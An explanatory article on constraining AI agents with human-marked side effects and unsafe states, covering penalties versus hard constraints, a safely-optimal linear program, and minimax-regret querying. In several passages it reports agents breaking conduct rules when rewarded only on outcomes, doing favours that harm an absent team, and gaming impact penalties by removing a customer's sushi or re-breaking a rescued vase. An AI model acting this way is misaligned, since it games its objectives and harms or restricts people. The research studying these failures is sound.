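# Human-marked side effects and unsafe states as constraints on AI agents

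## From a person's mark to a limit on the agent

An autonomous agent usually changes more of its surroundings than its task calls for. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state of the world that results from carrying out a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Many side effects are harmless, as when a robot crossing a room changes its own position and drains its battery. A side effect is negative when a person objects to it, and the agent often cannot work that out by itself. In one family of methods, a person therefore marks a feature of the surroundings as off limits or labels particular situations as unsafe, and the agent turns those marks into a penalty or a prohibition.

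### Why a stated task leaves things out

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study the problem in a small simulated room. A user wants a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The other three routes go through door 1, which is open, and then door 2, which the robot has to open. One requires moving box 1, another requires moving box 2, and the third goes around all the boxes. The user knows which boxes hold something fragile, but the robot does not know this or whether anyone minds a dirty carpet or an open door.

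Planners describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a) gives the points the agent earns for taking action a in state s. An MDP also has a starting state and a discount factor γ, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

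An MDP is factored when each state is a list of values for named features. Zhang and colleagues write states this way in their slides, and in that notation the room at the start looks like this:

(RobotLocation = bottom left, Door1 = open, Door2 = closed, Door3 = closed, Carpet = clean, Box1 = in place, Box2 = in place, Box3 = in place, Switch = on)

Even this toy room has many states. If each box is either in place or moved, the eight features other than the robot's location have two values each, which makes 256 combinations for every spot where the robot can stand.

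A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its expected reward is the total it would collect on average from the starting state:

V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Solving the MDP means finding the policy π with the highest V. Suppose that the robot loses one point per step, that γ is 1, and that the four routes take 8, 10, 11 and 13 steps. (These step counts are invented; only the order of the routes comes from the paper.) The totals are −8, −10, −11 and −13, so the robot takes the 8-step route, which crosses the carpet. It would cross the carpet even if that saved only a hundredth of a step, because the carpet is part of the state but has no effect on the reward.

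Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to anything else in it. An agent that optimises this reward may, without malfunctioning, cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on the task. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) give the example of a self-driving car that speeds through a puddle and soaks nearby pedestrians, which is optimal if the car's model counts only travel time. They also describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, spreading the mess around the house.

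Agents built on language models show the same pattern. *RLVP* (2026) trained such agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules of conduct, such as reading something before changing it or not repeating a request that was just refused. Breaking a rule did not affect whether a task counted as solved. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

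### Marking a feature and labelling a state

When the user of the switch robot says that the carpet must stay clean, that statement is a feature mark. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, such statements sort features into locked ones, which the robot knows it must not change, free ones, which it knows it may change, and unknown ones, about which nobody has told it anything. Their robot plans as though unknown features were locked. The single mark "Keep the carpet clean" rules out 128 of the 256 combinations above, wherever the robot stands. A feature counts as changed if it differs from its initial value, so if the carpet starts out dirty and is locked, the robot must not clean it.

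A state label is a person's judgment of a whole situation, or of one action in it. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a vacuuming robot that should not roll off a staircase, run over electrical cords or suck up its owner's possessions. Between runs, the owner reviews situations the robot has already met and labels each possible action safe or unsafe. This method is appealing partly because people find it more natural to give a yes or no than a number. It also suits a robot that perceives the house only as camera images, which have no "Carpet" entry for anyone to mark.

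Yes-or-no labels are hard to extend to unlabeled states, though. Bennett and colleagues give the example of states along a line, with safe labels clustered at one end and unsafe labels at the other. Even given that there is exactly one boundary, any state between the clusters could fall on either side of it. If people instead gave numerical safety scores that changed linearly with position, the robot could fit the trend and place the boundary fairly well, even with noisy scores.

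Marking a feature amounts to labeling a large set of states. For example, a mark on the carpet makes every state with a changed carpet unsafe. Feature marks cannot always be recovered from state labels, however. If a user labels as unsafe a state in which the carpet is dirty and door 2 is open, the robot cannot tell whether the problem is the carpet, the door, or only the two together. Labels can also express conditions that a lock on one feature cannot. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who accepts open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay closed. A person can label the states accordingly, but locking or freeing each door separately would not express this preference.

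A person may also approve or disapprove of an agent's action, as in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022). This is a state label too, because the person judges the action in a particular state. Saisubramanian et al. caution that people may find it hard to judge isolated actions, which reveal little of what the agent is doing overall.

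### Penalty or hard constraint

An agent can treat a person's mark as a penalty or as a hard constraint. A penalty is subtracted from the agent's reward, so the agent will accept it when the gain is larger. A hard constraint is a limit the agent must obey no matter how much reward it would gain by breaking it.

With the invented step counts, a penalty of 1 for dirtying the carpet gives the carpet route a total of −9, which is still the best. A penalty of 5 lowers it to −13, and the robot switches to the second route at −10. A hard constraint on the carpet rules out the first route however long the others are, and here it leads to the same second route. That route moves box 1, which may hold something fragile. If the user marked only the carpet and the robot assumes it may change anything unmarked, the mark shifts the risk from the carpet to the box.

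Penalties suit side effects that people would accept if avoiding them were too much trouble. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if a robot needs ten times as long to push a box around a rug, its user may prefer some dirt on the rug. A hard constraint doesn't allow that trade-off, and it can also leave the agent with no way to complete its task. For example, locking both the carpet and door 2 blocks all four routes to the switch.

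The argument for constraints is that someone has to decide how large a penalty should be, often in awkward units, such as how many seconds a clean rug is worth, and a penalty set too low fails to stop the behaviour. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. An explicit penalty on harmful favours lowered the share of the experiment's trap favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also lowered the overall rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. Feedback that traced broken tests to the code responsible reduced the harmful share slightly more, to 20.7%, while favours became more common.

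The penalty in *RLVP* worked far better on its controlled tasks, bringing rule violations close to zero with little loss of task success. This is probably partly because those violations were easy to verify, so training could attach the penalty to the right behaviour. People's objections to a dirty carpet or a moved box are rarely as easy to check.

The two outputs can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues list a heavy penalty on unsafe states as one possible way to encode a safety constraint, and in the switch room, where the result of every action is certain, a penalty of 1,000 on the carpet would be enough to enforce the constraint. When outcomes are uncertain, the two differ, because an agent that weighs a finite penalty will accept a small enough chance of incurring it.

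Either kind of input can feed either kind of output:

| | Penalty | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature mark** | Amodei and colleagues: the robot receives negative reward for knocking over a vase | Zhang and colleagues: the robot never enters a state in which a locked carpet is dirty |
| **State label** | Saisubramanian and colleagues: an action that a person disapproves of in a given state carries a fixed cost | Bennett and colleagues: the vacuuming robot takes only actions that it already knows to be safe |

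### Origins

The idea that a person's prohibition should outrank the agent's task dates back at least to Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). The paper describes a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. It proposes two commands for users. A "dont-disturb" constraint overrides the agent's goal, so an agent that can free the disk only by deleting protected files should refuse the order. A "restore" constraint tells the agent to put things back when it finishes, for example by recompressing files it had to unpack, but the goal takes priority if the two conflict. The paper's planner relied on complete and correct information about the starting state and on the agent being the only cause of change.

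In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the side-effect problem for agents that learn from reward. A designer who worries in advance about a vase can attach a negative reward to breaking it, but any real environment contains so many things an agent could disrupt that it may be infeasible to identify and penalise every disruption. In several of their suggestions, Amodei and colleagues sought a general measure of impact that would not need a list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues continued in that direction in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), with an automatic reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

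A general measure of impact does not settle which changes people mind, and Amodei and colleagues noted that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh focused on permission, asking which features a robot may change for a particular user and which are worth asking the user about. They contrast this with the approach of Amodei and colleagues, which they summarise as penalising all side effects. That summary is narrow, since the paper it describes contains half a dozen proposals, but the contrast is fair because the robot in the 2018 paper can consult its user.

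The agent also starts with a complete model of the room, so it can predict that crossing the carpet will dirty it, but it lacks the user's opinion. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, studied an agent that does not know in advance that its actions have side effects. This agent collects feedback after deployment, learns a penalty function from it and plans again. The penalty is a second objective, ranked below the task, rather than a term added to the task reward. A quantity called slack sets how much task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects.

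### From expression to enforcement

A mark can pass through four stages before it affects the agent's behaviour. In the first, expression, the person puts an objection into a form the agent can use. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a range of forms, from a yes or no on an action to a correction of what the robot did. These forms differ in how much the robot can learn from them and how much effort they require from the person.

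People rarely mark everything that matters, so the next step is for the agent to ask. Zhang and colleagues write that users often lack the "time, patience, or foresight" to mark everything. In the example from their slides, the robot asks whether it may move box 1 or box 2, and the user allows only box 1. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) later worked on how an agent can ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

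In the third stage, generalisation, the agent extends the answers to cases that nobody has judged. State labels depend heavily on generalisation because each label covers only one situation. Feature marks depend on it less, but permission to move box 1 does not extend to box 3 unless the robot has reason to treat the boxes alike.

During enforcement, the agent applies the result to its actions as a penalty or a hard constraint. The reliability of this stage depends on the stages before it. Bennett and colleagues' agent considers every candidate safety rule that fits the labels so far and takes only actions that all of them classify as safe. It has a known safe policy, such as standing still, to fall back on. It never takes an unsafe action if the true rule is among the candidates.

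## Planning with locked, free and unknown features

The 2018 method of Zhang and colleagues starts once the user has marked some features of the room and left the rest unmentioned. It treats the marks as constraints and solves an optimisation problem to find the best plan that obeys them. The robot can also solve the problem several times under different assumptions about the user to work out which unmentioned features could ever affect its plan, so it has no reason to ask about the others.

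### What the robot knows and what the user knows

While the robot has free, locked and unknown features, the user has only free and locked ones, having no doubt about any of them. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot's knowledge is incomplete but never wrong:

Free(robot) ⊆ Free(user) and Locked(robot) ⊆ Locked(user)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. When the task begins, the robot's location and the switch are free, because the robot cannot do what the user asked without changing them. The carpet, the three boxes and the three doors are unknown.

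Because the robot treats unknown features as locked, it changes only features in Free(robot). All of these are in Free(user), so the robot never changes anything the user wants left alone. This guarantee fails if the robot wrongly believes that a feature is free. If the user frees box 1 after forgetting what is inside, the robot will move it without checking further. If the robot wrongly believes that a feature is locked, it only loses some time.

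Someone also has to free the features that change no matter what the robot does. Zhang and colleagues list the current time as a possible feature, and a robot's battery drains as it moves. If the state includes the battery level and nobody has freed it, the rule forbids every plan that uses power.

### The linear program

A safely-optimal policy has the highest expected reward among policies that never visit a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. Zhang and colleagues find one with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns. Each unknown is an occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot will be in state s and take action a, with later visits discounted by γ.

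If γ is 1 and the robot follows a fixed route in a room where nothing happens by chance, x(s, a) is 1 for each step on the route and 0 everywhere else. If door 2 stuck half the time, the robot would need two tries on average to open it, so x(in front of door 2, open the door) would be 2.

The program is to maximise

Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to these constraints:

1. Σₐ′ x(s′, a′) = γ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀), for every state s′
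2. x(s, a) = 0, for every action a and every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value
3. x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

The objective is the policy's expected reward, V(π). It sums, over all state-action pairs, the expected number of visits times the reward. For a 15-step route that loses one point per step, V(π) is −15.

Constraint 1 keeps the visits consistent with how the room works. The left side is the number of times the robot acts in state s′. The right side is the number of times it arrives there, plus δ(s′, s₀), which is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. In other words, the robot has to leave each state as often as it enters. Without this constraint, the solver could set every x to zero and report a cost of nothing for a robot that neither moves nor stands still. (When γ is 1, the episode also has to end somewhere. In this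 example it ends when the robot turns off the switch.)

Constraint 2 contains the user's marks. It bans states, and together with constraint 1 it also bans actions. If the robot never acts in a state with a dirty carpet, the left side of constraint 1 is zero for that state, so the number of arrivals must also be zero. Any action with some chance of leading there must therefore have zero occupancy.

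Constraint 3 only says that the robot cannot visit a state a negative number of times.

The solver's output determines the policy by simple division:

π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

Zhang and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that the denominator is zero for states the robot never expects to visit, so the policy is undefined there. This does no harm if the robot's model of the room is right. But if a box slides off a stack for a reason the model leaves out, the plan has no instruction for what to do next.

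The 2020 paper adds a constraint that requires the robot's occupancy of goal states to reach a set minimum. Otherwise, a robot that lacks the permissions it needs could satisfy every safety constraint by staying where it is. Zhang and colleagues say they use a linear program instead of a dynamic programming method such as value iteration because it lets them add a constraint like this.

### The room under different permissions

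The table below gives each route a value in place of the earlier step counts. These values are also invented, and the differences between the four original routes are unchanged. The last route is new and lets the robot reach the switch without changing anything.

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet route | Carpet | −6 |
| Box 1 route | Box 1, door 2 | −8 |
| Box 2 route | Box 2, door 2 | −9 |
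| Door route | Door 2 | −11 |
| Long way round | None | −15 |

The safely-optimal route depends on what the user has freed so far:

| Features the user has freed | Safely-optimal route | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Long way round | −15 |
| Box 1 | Long way round | −15 |
| Door 2 | Door route | −11 |
| Door 2, box 2 | Box 2 route | −9 |
| Door 2, box 1, box 2 | Box 1 route | −8 |
| Carpet | Carpet route | −6 |

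If the user doesn't mind a dirty carpet but never says so, the robot loses nine points by being cautious. Permission to move box 1 adds no points by itself, because the robot would still have to open door 2. Once door 2 is free, permission to move box 1 adds three points. Permission to move box 2 then adds two points, but only if box 1 is still off limits.

Freeing a feature never makes the robot's best plan worse, because every route it could take before is still available. Without the long way round, the first two rows would have no solution, and the robot would have to get permission before it could do anything useful. The 2020 paper addresses this situation.

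### Dominating policies and relevant features

The robot does not know which of the seven unknown features the user would label as free and which as locked, but it can consider all 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. A dominating policy is one that is safely optimal for at least one of these possibilities. A feature is relevant if some dominating policy changes it.

In this room, the dominating policies are the five routes in the table, and the relevant features are the carpet, box 1, box 2 and door 2. Box 3, door 1 and door 3 are irrelevant because even freeing all three would not give the robot a better plan. An irrelevant feature can still matter a great deal to the user. For example, box 3 might hold the most valuable thing in the room, but it is irrelevant to planning because the robot has no reason to go near it.

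Solving 128 linear programs to find five routes would be wasteful. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, DomPolicies, builds up the dominating policies and the relevant features together. It starts with an empty list of relevant features and then repeats these steps:

1. Take the smallest set of listed features that it has not yet tried. On the first pass, this is the empty set.
2. Lock the features in that set, treat all other unknown features as free, and solve the linear program.
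3. Save the resulting policy and add any unknown features it changes to the list.

The algorithm stops when it has dealt with every subset of the list. In the room, it solves the program five times:

| Features locked | Best route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Carpet route | Carpet |
| Carpet | Box 1 route | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Box 2 route | Box 2, door 2 |
| Carpet, door 2 | Long way round | None |
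| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Door route | Door 2 |

The four relevant features have 16 subsets, and DomPolicies skips 11 of them with a pruning rule. Suppose the best policy with a set L locked changes the features in a set R. That policy is still allowed when a larger set is locked, as long as the larger set contains L and shares no features with R. Locking more features cannot make a better policy available, so DomPolicies does not need to solve the program again.

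With nothing locked, for example, the best route changes only the carpet. It is therefore still the best route for the seven subsets made up of box 1, box 2, door 2 or any combination of them. The box 1 route doesn't change box 2, so it is still the best for an eighth subset, the carpet and box 2. The last three subsets all contain the carpet and door 2. The long way round is already the best route with those two locked, and it changes nothing, so no further lock can rule it out.

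Zhang and colleagues report the same count, 11 of 16, for their version of the room, which has no long way round. In that version, the robot has no route when the carpet and door 2 are both locked. The algorithm can skip larger sets that include both, because locking more features will not restore a route.

### Why the algorithm misses nothing

Zhang and colleagues prove that DomPolicies does not miss any policy that is optimal only when box 3 is locked, even though it never tries locking that box.

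Suppose the carpet, box 3 and door 3 are locked. Of these, only the carpet is on the algorithm's final list. The algorithm has dealt with every subset of that list, so it already has the best policy with only the carpet locked, which is the box 1 route. That policy cannot change box 3 or door 3. If it did, the algorithm would have added them to the list. The box 1 route is therefore still allowed when all three features are locked, and it must still be the best, because extra locks never make a better route available. The same argument works for any set of locked features, so DomPolicies finds every dominating policy.

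The proof assumes that each set of locks has a single best policy. If two routes tie, the solver may return either, and the list of relevant features can depend on which one it returns. Suppose the carpet route took as long as a route that changes nothing. If the solver returned the carpet route, the carpet would go on the list, and the robot might then ask the user a question whose answer couldn't improve its plan.

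### How the cost grows

In the worst case, DomPolicies solves 2ⁿ linear programs for n relevant features. The actual number depends on the layout. If the robot can reach the switch by crossing any one of n carpets, and it always prefers them in the same order, the algorithm needs only n + 1 programs. It locks the best carpet, then the best two, and so on. If the carpets lie one after another along a single route and each has its own detour, every combination of locks produces a different policy. With 20 such carpets, the algorithm would have to solve more than a million programs.

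Each program can also be large. On a floor of 36 squares, the room has 36 × 256 = 9,216 states, and every additional two-valued feature doubles that number. *Budgeted Learning of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (2012) describes the same obstacle in a different planning problem, where standard methods take time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features.

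Locking features reduces computation because the solver can drop every state that constraint 2 rules out. With all seven unknown features locked, only 72 of the 9,216 states remain. The fully cautious plan therefore takes the least computation, and the programs that take the most are those in which DomPolicies assumes that the user objects to very little.

Approximate solvers can handle bigger problems, but Zhang and colleagues warn that these solvers may lose the guarantee of safety, optimality, or both. They are less concerned about approximations inside DomPolicies, because it computes policies for hypothetical users, which the robot uses only to decide what to ask. An approximation there might miss a relevant feature and lead to a less useful question, but the robot's behaviour stays safe as long as the plan it carries out obeys the real constraints. As a shortcut, they suggest skipping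 policies that change more unknown features than the robot could ask about.

### When outcomes are uncertain

Constraint 2 works well in the switch room because every action there has only one possible outcome. It becomes very restrictive when there is any randomness, because the robot may not take any action that could lead to a forbidden state, however unlikely that is.

Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of nudging a locked box out of place. Over the 15 steps of the long way round, the total risk is about 1.5%. Many users would accept that risk, but the linear program has no solution because every step might change a locked feature.

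In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues mention the alternative of putting an upper bound on the robot's occupancy of unsafe states instead of requiring it to be zero, but they do not develop the idea. Choosing the bound takes some care because occupancy measures how long the robot spends in unsafe states, not the probability of entering one. If a nudged box stays out of place, a nudge on the second step adds 13 steps in an unsafe state, while a nudge on the fourteenth adds only one, even though the damage is the same.

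In the example, the expected number of steps the robot takes with a box out of place is about 0.1, several times the 1.5% probability that it moves a box at all. If a user accepted a 2% risk and entered 0.02 as the bound, the robot would still not set off. To limit the probability itself, the constraint would have to count only the moments when a locked feature first changes.

### Changes the robot can undo

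A locked feature must keep its value throughout the task, so if a door's position is locked, the robot may not open the door even if it closes it again straight away. Many users would be happy for the robot to open the door as long as it closed it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call a feature revertible if the robot may change it during the task but has to restore its initial value by the end. Weld and Etzioni's "restore" command served a similar purpose.

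If the user only wants a door closed afterwards, the door is revertible and needs a narrower ban in the linear program. The robot may act while door 2 is open, but it may not finish the task until the door is closed. Closing it takes one extra step, so the door route falls from −11 to −12 and the box 1 route from −8 to −9. Both are still much better than the long way round.

Restoring a feature does not undo what happened in the meantime. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of a bad side effect is a cat that escapes through a door the robot left open. If the cat gets out while the robot is on its way to the switch, closing the door afterwards makes things worse. Protecting the cat would require making its location a feature too.

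### Permissions that depend on each other

The three-way division also assumes that each feature is free or locked regardless of the others. It cannot represent a user who accepts open interior doors only while the exterior doors stay closed. Constraint 2 could handle that preference, since it can ban any set of states, including just those in which an interior and an exterior door are both open.

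DomPolicies is the difficult part because, if permissions can depend on combinations of values, it may have to consider every relevant combination. In the worst case, there are as many combinations as states. Zhang and colleagues suggest simplifying in ways that stay safe. For example, the robot can treat a door as revertible even if the user would sometimes allow it to stay open.

The robot can also ask fewer questions when permissions are related. If it knows that the user feels the same way about all the boxes, it can ask about one and apply the answer to the rest. Treating the boxes as a group would reduce the number of relevant features in the room from four to three.

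### Whitelisting and changes the robot did not cause

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), also proposed that an agent should avoid all changes except permitted ones. In his method, whitelisting, the agent divides what it perceives into objects and keeps a probability for what each one is, such as 80% vase and 20% something else. It receives a penalty in proportion to how much its actions shift those probabilities, unless that kind of change is on the whitelist. The agent learns the whitelist from examples of acceptable changes.

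In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases on its way to the goal. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelisting agent completed every level without breaking any.

Each whitelist entry permits a change in one direction, so a person can allow mending a vase but not breaking one, while a lock on the vase would forbid both. An entry also covers every object of a given kind, which saves effort but means the user can't treat door 2 and door 3 differently. Whitelisting penalizes changes that aren't on the list, whereas a lock is a hard constraint.

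TurnTrout argues that an incomplete whitelist leads to "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". The same is true of treating unknown features as locked, provided that the agent's description of the world includes whatever could go wrong. TurnTrout gives an example where the description is incomplete. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the agent receives no penalty because the object is still a hard drive. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) make a related criticism of Zhang and colleagues' method in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They call the method promising but not general in its present form, because it relies on state features.

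TurnTrout was more worried about what he called clinginess. A whitelisting agent has a reason to prevent unlisted changes even when other people make them. The easiest way to avoid penalties might be to put objects in protective storage where nobody can touch them. In the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*, a reader whom TurnTrout addresses as Abram called this the method's most damning failure. He argued that a safeguard should not make a well-behaved agent worse, and that this one would give such an agent a motive to reduce everyone's impact on the world.

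Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the effect with penalties based on how much an agent reduces what is still achievable. In their simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Without a penalty, it mostly left the sushi alone. With either of two such penalties measured against the starting state, it removed the dish, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

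The interference stopped when the penalty instead compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But that comparison caused a different problem in a test that rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by simulating what would follow from each action and from skipping only that action, then comparing the two.

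TurnTrout doubted that a simple comparison with inaction would solve clinginess when people are involved, because people react to what the agent does. If the agent's behaviour leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, the agent is still penalised for it and so has a reason to restrict them.

Locked features can produce the same behaviour more rigidly. Constraint 2 forbids states in which a locked feature differs from its initial value, whoever changed it. Suppose the carpet's cleanliness is locked, and a housemate is going to cross the carpet in muddy shoes ten steps into the robot's 15-step route. The robot can't take that route, because it would spend the last five steps in forbidden states. Its own location is free, so it may stand in the housemate's way, but if it doesn't block the housemate, it has no safe plan.

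Zhang and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that only the robot changes features, and they leave relaxing the assumption to future work. One fix would be to compare each locked feature with the value it would have had if the robot had done nothing. The robot could then continue after the housemate crossed the carpet, but it would need to model the housemate as well as the room. It would also have to let a locked vase fall if the vase was going to fall anyway.

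## Choosing which features to ask about

The robot in the switch room has narrowed its seven unknown features to the four that could affect its plan: the carpet, box 1, box 2 and door 2. Few people want to answer four questions before a robot crosses a room, and a larger building might have dozens of relevant features. Zhang and colleagues worked on two versions of this problem. In their 2018 paper, the robot already has a safe route and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. In their 2020 paper, it starts without a known safe route and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

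### Improving on a safe route

In the 2018 setting, a single question can cover k features, and the user answers yes or no for each. Afterwards, the robot may change an unknown feature only if it asked about that feature and the user said yes. Let q be the set of features the robot asks about and c the set the user would in fact allow. The post-response utility of the question is

u(q, c) = the highest V(π) among policies that change no unknown feature outside q ∩ c

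where q ∩ c means the features that are in both sets. Suppose the user would allow door 2 and box 1 but not the carpet. If the robot asks about the carpet and door 2, it learns that it may open the door, and it takes the door route, worth −11. If it had asked about door 2 and box 1, it could have taken the box 1 route, worth −8. With this user, the first question does worse by three points.

The robot doesn't know c, so it looks at the worst case. The pairwise maximum regret of asking q when it could have asked q′ is the largest gap that any set of permissions could produce:

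PMR(q, q′) = max over c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

The maximum regret of q, MR(q), is its largest pairwise regret against any other question about k features. The minimax-regret query is the question with the lowest MR. The calculation is like a game against an imaginary adversary, who sees the robot's question and then chooses the user's preferences and a rival question to make the gap between the two questions as wide as possible.

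With the route values from the previous section, the calculation for the room comes out like this:

| Question | Worst case for this question | Value with the best rival question | Value with this question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k = 1** | | | | |
| Carpet | Only door 2 is free | −11 | −15 | 4 |
| Door 2, box 1 or box 2 | Only the carpet is free | −6 | −15 | 9 |
| **k = 2** | | | | |
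| Carpet and door 2 | Door 2 and box 1 are free | −8 | −11 | 3 |
| Carpet and either box | Door 2 and box 1 are free | −8 | −15 | 7 |
| Any pair without the carpet | Only the carpet is free | −6 | −15 | 9 |

If the robot can ask about only one feature, it asks about the carpet. If it can ask about two, it also asks about door 2, because permission to move a box is useless while the door stays shut.

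Regret compares a question only with other questions about the same number of features. Suppose the robot asks only about the carpet and the user says no, but the user would have allowed both door 2 and box 1. The robot takes the long way round at −15, seven points worse than the box 1 route. The question's regret is only 4, because no question about a single feature could have made the box 1 route available.

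### Why regret?

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, had already used minimax regret to decide what to ask a user whose reward function is only partly known. They ask about numbers, such as whether the reward for an action in some state is at least b. They contrast regret with maximin, a more common criterion that picks the option with the best worst-case value, and find that maximin leads to overly conservative policies. Maximin would not help the robot choose a question in the switch room, because the user might refuse everything it asks about, so every question has the same worst-case value of −15.

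The other alternative is to assign probabilities to the user's answers and pick the question with the best expected result. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret partly because its guarantee holds for every possible user. However, a regret-minimising robot ignores information about people in general. Suppose that 2% of users would allow a dirty carpet, while 90% would allow an open door 2 and 90% would allow box 1 to be moved. Asking about door 2 and box 1 then gives an expected value of about −9.0, compared with −11.3 for asking about the carpet and door 2. The minimax-regret robot still asks about the carpet, because a user might allow only the dirty carpet.

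Low regret in one room is also little evidence of low regret in the next. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the general point that a minimax regret bound for one set of available options does not usually carry over to another. It also notes that the method gives no advance limit on how many questions it will take to reduce regret to a chosen level.

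### Finding the best question without trying them all

With ten relevant features and k = 4, there are 210 possible questions. Comparing each one with all the others, for every set of permissions a user might have, would take far too long. Zhang and colleagues first reduce the number of cases the adversary has to check. The adversary gains nothing by freeing features that its own route doesn't need, since extra permissions can only help the robot. It can therefore check only the dominating policies that change at most k unknown features, assuming each time that the user allows exactly what that policy requires. In the switch room, that means checking five routes.

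Two theorems then reduce the number of questions the robot has to evaluate. The algorithm that uses them is called MMRQ-k.

Under the first theorem, a list of features is sufficient if the adversary's best reply to every k-feature question from the list changes only features on the list. The best question from the list is then also the best question overall. MMRQ-k builds such a list by starting with the features in one initial question and adding any others that the adversary's replies change, until the list stops growing.

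In the room with k = 2, suppose the robot starts with the carpet and door 2. The adversary replies with the box 1 route, so box 1 joins the list, which now contains two more pairs. The adversary answers the carpet and box 1 with the box 1 route again, and it answers door 2 and box 1 with the carpet route. Neither reply adds a new feature to the list, so the robot stops after evaluating three of the six possible pairs, without having to consider box 2.

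The second theorem, query dominance, lets the robot reject a question by comparing it with one it has already evaluated. Suppose it has evaluated a question about the two boxes and found a maximum regret of 9, because the user might allow only the carpet. Any other question that leaves out the carpet must also have a maximum regret of at least 9, for the same reason. In general, a new question can have a lower maximum regret only if it asks about a feature that the old question left out and that the adversary's route against the old question needs.

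How much computation these theorems save depends on the layout. Suppose the robot can cross any one of n carpets and prefers them in a fixed order. With k = 2, MMRQ-k has to consider only the first three carpets to determine that the robot should ask about the first two, however large n is. In another layout, it has to evaluate every pair.

### When careful choice mattered

Zhang and colleagues tested MMRQ-k on a simulated 6-by-6 grid with ten clean carpets placed at random. The robot started in one corner and had to reach a switch in the opposite corner, moving north, east or northeast. It received no penalty for crossing a carpeted square and a random penalty of up to 1 for crossing any other, so walking on carpets generally lowered its total penalty. The left column and top row never had carpets, so there was always a safe route. The robot could ask one question before it moved. The researchers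 ran 1,500 trials that differed only in where the carpets lay.

The experiments compared MMRQ-k with brute force, random questions and a greedy method called Chain of Adversaries. The greedy method starts with an empty question, finds the route an adversary would use against it, adds the features that route changes, and repeats until it has k features or can add no more. Each question was scored from 0 to 1, where 0 means it is as good as the minimax-regret query and 1 means it gives the robot no useful information.

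MMRQ-k matched brute force every time and ran much faster than it as k grew. The greedy method was faster still and often did just as well when k was small. When k was close to the number of unknown carpets, nearly any question was good, because it covered almost everything. MMRQ-k had its largest advantage with ten relevant carpets and a question about four of them. It was bound to come first, because the score measures exactly what it minimises. But the other methods usually fell well behind only when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about some but not most of them.

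In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, the greedy method chooses a question with a worst-case regret of 10, while the best question has a worst-case regret of 1. These numbers fit a layout with four routes. The best route crosses carpets 1 and 2 and has no penalty. A second route crosses only carpet 1 and has a penalty of 1, a third crosses carpet 3 and has a penalty of 10, and the route without carpets has a penalty of 20. The greedy robot asks about carpets 1 and 2 because they are on the best route. If carpet 1 is locked, it has to take the route without carpets, even if the user would have allowed it to cross carpet 3. A robot that asks about carpets 1 and 3 instead loses at most the one point it could have saved by crossing carpet 2.

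The greedy method made a similar mistake when Zhang and colleagues added revertible doors. It asked only whether door 2 was locked and whether it was revertible. MMRQ-k asked about door 2 and the carpet, because closing a door again takes only one extra step.

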